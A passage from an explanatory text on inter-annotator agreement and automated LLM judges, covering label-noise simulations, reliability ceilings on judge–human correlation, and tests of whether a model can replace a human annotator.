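They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one correct label out of five. In a real study, the feature might be the pitch and rhythm of an utterance and the label its role in a conversation. They then changed some of the labels to imitate a human annotator's mistakes and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the resulting items. They tested the network on the other 1,000, once against the labels with mistakes and once against the correct ones. A real study has only the annotators' labels, so it can't make the second comparison.

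The researchers varied in eight steps how strongly the feature predicted the label, and in 200 steps how many mistakes the annotator made, covering kappa values from 0 to 1. They also compared simulated annotators who chose wrong labels at random with others who overused the rarest of the five labels.

Random mistakes did little harm, even when kappa was very low, because they contained no pattern for the network to learn. The network was more accurate than the usual test indicated, because the test counted its correct labels as errors wherever the annotator had mislabeled the item.

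Overuse of one label had the opposite effect. The network learned to overuse the label too, and it scored well on the usual test because the test labels had the same fault. Below a certain kappa, measured performance was higher than real performance. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, it happened at values that researchers commonly tolerate. With a weak relationship, it could happen even above 0.8, presumably because the network had little else to learn. Reidsma and Carletta report that using alpha instead of kappa made no marked difference.

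An automated judge trained on ratings of reasoning carries the same risk. If annotators give a 4 whenever they are unsure, the judge will learn to do so too, and it will look accurate when researchers test it on more scores from those annotators.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking whether disagreements are random by looking only at the items on which two annotators disagreed. If they are random, one annotator's label for such an item should not help to predict the other's. The labels will be related if, for example, one annotator often labels rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions and the other labels them correctly.

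This test needs adapting for ratings of reasoning. On a five-point scale, most disagreements are between neighbouring scores, so the two annotators' scores will be related even if all their errors are random. With a yes-or-no question the test can't work, since every disagreement pairs a yes with a no. Researchers can look instead at who gave the higher score. Suppose annotators A and B disagree on 60 traces, and each gave the higher score on 30. If A gave the higher score on 25 of the 30 longest traces and on only 5 of the 30 shortest, A rewards length more than B does, even though the even split overall looks like noise. Researchers can run the same check for the subject of the problem or for the model that wrote the trace. In a small sample a real pattern may not show up, and a bias that A and B share produces no disagreement to examine.

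Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, accept that a model can tolerate wrong labels scattered at random over all the items, but they expect real disagreement to be less evenly spread. Annotators may agree on easy items and label hard ones almost at random, and hard items probably resemble each other. A model trained on those labels can learn false patterns.

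Coin-flipping also affects tests of automated judges, even if researchers keep only the items on which annotators agreed. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items with two equally common labels and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that up to 125 of those 900 agreements could be coin flips that happened to match. Two equally good systems could then differ by as many as 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test set, by chance alone. That limit is deliberately cautious, but a standard large-sample approximation they mention still gives about 16 answers, or 1.8%, which is more than many published improvements.

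Low overall agreement doesn't rule out a good test set either. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa may be only about 0.64. But five people guessing between two labels would rarely all choose the same one, so chance probably accounts for at most about 5% of those 660 labels.

### How closely a judge can match people

Researchers usually check an automated judge by correlating its scores with human ones. Random errors in the human scores weaken this correlation, as they do any other. According to classical test theory, which underlies these calculations, a judge that always gave the deserved score would have an expected correlation with human ratings equal to the square root of their reliability:

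$$\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84 \text{ with one annotator} \qquad \sqrt{0.875} = 0.94 \text{ with the average of three}$$

A correlation of 0.75 is therefore close to the limit if the judge is compared with one annotator, but leaves more room for improvement if the judge is compared with the average of three. A judge can exceed the single-annotator limit of 0.84 by imitating that annotator's personal habits, because the theory counts those habits as error.

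Both limits are above 0.7, so a model can agree with people more than people agree with each other, contrary to a common belief. This is possible because both annotators' errors reduce their agreement with each other, while only an annotator's own errors reduce their agreement with a perfect judge.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this with simulations. Two very inconsistent annotators sorted items into two groups, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35, because it had learned the pattern in their labels without reproducing their inconsistency. The model could still do better than the annotators when one consistently used a label more readily than the other. It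 did worse when they relied heavily on information it didn't have. For example, an automated judge that can't follow a proof may agree with mathematicians less than they agree with each other.

In practice, many judges are far below the limit. In *T1-Bench*, where alpha for coherence was 0.687, six people rated each conversation. Their average has a reliability of about 0.93, so a perfect judge should correlate with it at about 0.96. The actual judge, a version of Google's Gemma 4, correlated with the average at 0.457 for coherence and 0.525 for helpfulness. These are rank correlations, for which the limit is only approximate. With 60 conversations, the true correlation for coherence could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, which is still far below 0.96.

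The paper concludes that agreement between the judge and the annotators is "moderate yet reliable" and supports using the judge in place of people. The annotators' alpha is not evidence for that conclusion. It shows that people ranked the conversations fairly consistently, so noisy human scores are a less likely explanation for the judge's failure to reproduce their ranking. One possible cause is that the judge used only a small part of its scale. In the main results, eleven of the twelve models had average coherence scores between 4.74 and 4.99 out of 5. If the judge also gave most of the 60 sampled conversations a 5, its scores would barely distinguish them.

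A judge with a modest correlation can still rank models correctly if its errors are random, because random errors cancel out over many traces, but a bias towards one model's style does not. The judge in the story study correlated at 0.644 with average human ratings of an earlier set of stories. This was a strong result, because the reliability of those averages was 0.60, which limits the correlation to about 0.77. It was probably slightly inflated, though, because the researchers had used the same stories to choose the judge's settings. On the new stories, the judge preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of the pairs, while the readers gave it 55.2% of their votes.

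Noise could explain part of that gap, because inconsistent readers pull any vote towards 50%. It can't easily explain the comparison between two DeepSeek models, in which readers gave the reasoning model 42.9% of their votes but the judge preferred it in 95% of the pairs. In one pair, all seven readers chose the other model's story, but the judge did not.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

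There is no obvious threshold for a good enough correlation, so several teams have proposed testing more directly whether a model rates reasoning at least about as well as another person would.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one annotator at a time. For each item, they check whether the model's rating or the omitted annotator's is closer to the remaining annotators' ratings. The model beats the omitted annotator if its ratings are closer reliably often, after an allowance for its lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tried could pass.

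He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replace each annotator in turn with a model, recompute alpha, and test whether it stays about the same. A model passed this test on a set of film ratings but not on PolitiFact, a set of political statements rated for truthfulness. The PolitiFact result means only that the data did not establish equivalence. A model can also fail by being more consistent than people, because alpha then rises too far.

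Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid that problem by testing only whether alpha falls. Their test also works when different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may grow by a tenth, so if human alpha is 0.7, alpha with the model must stay reliably above 0.67.

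The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets, although not every model could handle every dataset. Models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. In this selection of the results, every human alpha is at least 0.6:

| Dataset | Alpha, three people | Alpha, two people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
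| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 0.72 | 0.41 to 0.73 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 |

Alpha among human raters is a poor guide to whether a model can replace them. People agreed equally well on CEBaB and ConvAbuse, but every model passed on CEBaB and some did much worse than a person on ConvAbuse. No model passed on the Loneliness data, where people agreed most.

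One of the datasets, made up of labelled photographs, has known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test picked out accurate models. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

Where no correct answers exist, a pass shows only that the model is about as good as the people in the study. That standard is very low if those people agree on almost nothing. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by matching the majority's ratings while failing to reflect a minority that sees the items differently.

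Untrained annotators also make the test easier to pass. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three people who had no training and had not practised on trial texts. The paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably have agreed better, and limits its conclusion to how models compare with people working under the same conditions. If a study of reasoning traces recruits casual readers, finds an alpha of 0.7 and shows that a model can replace one of them, it has not shown that the model can replace an expert.
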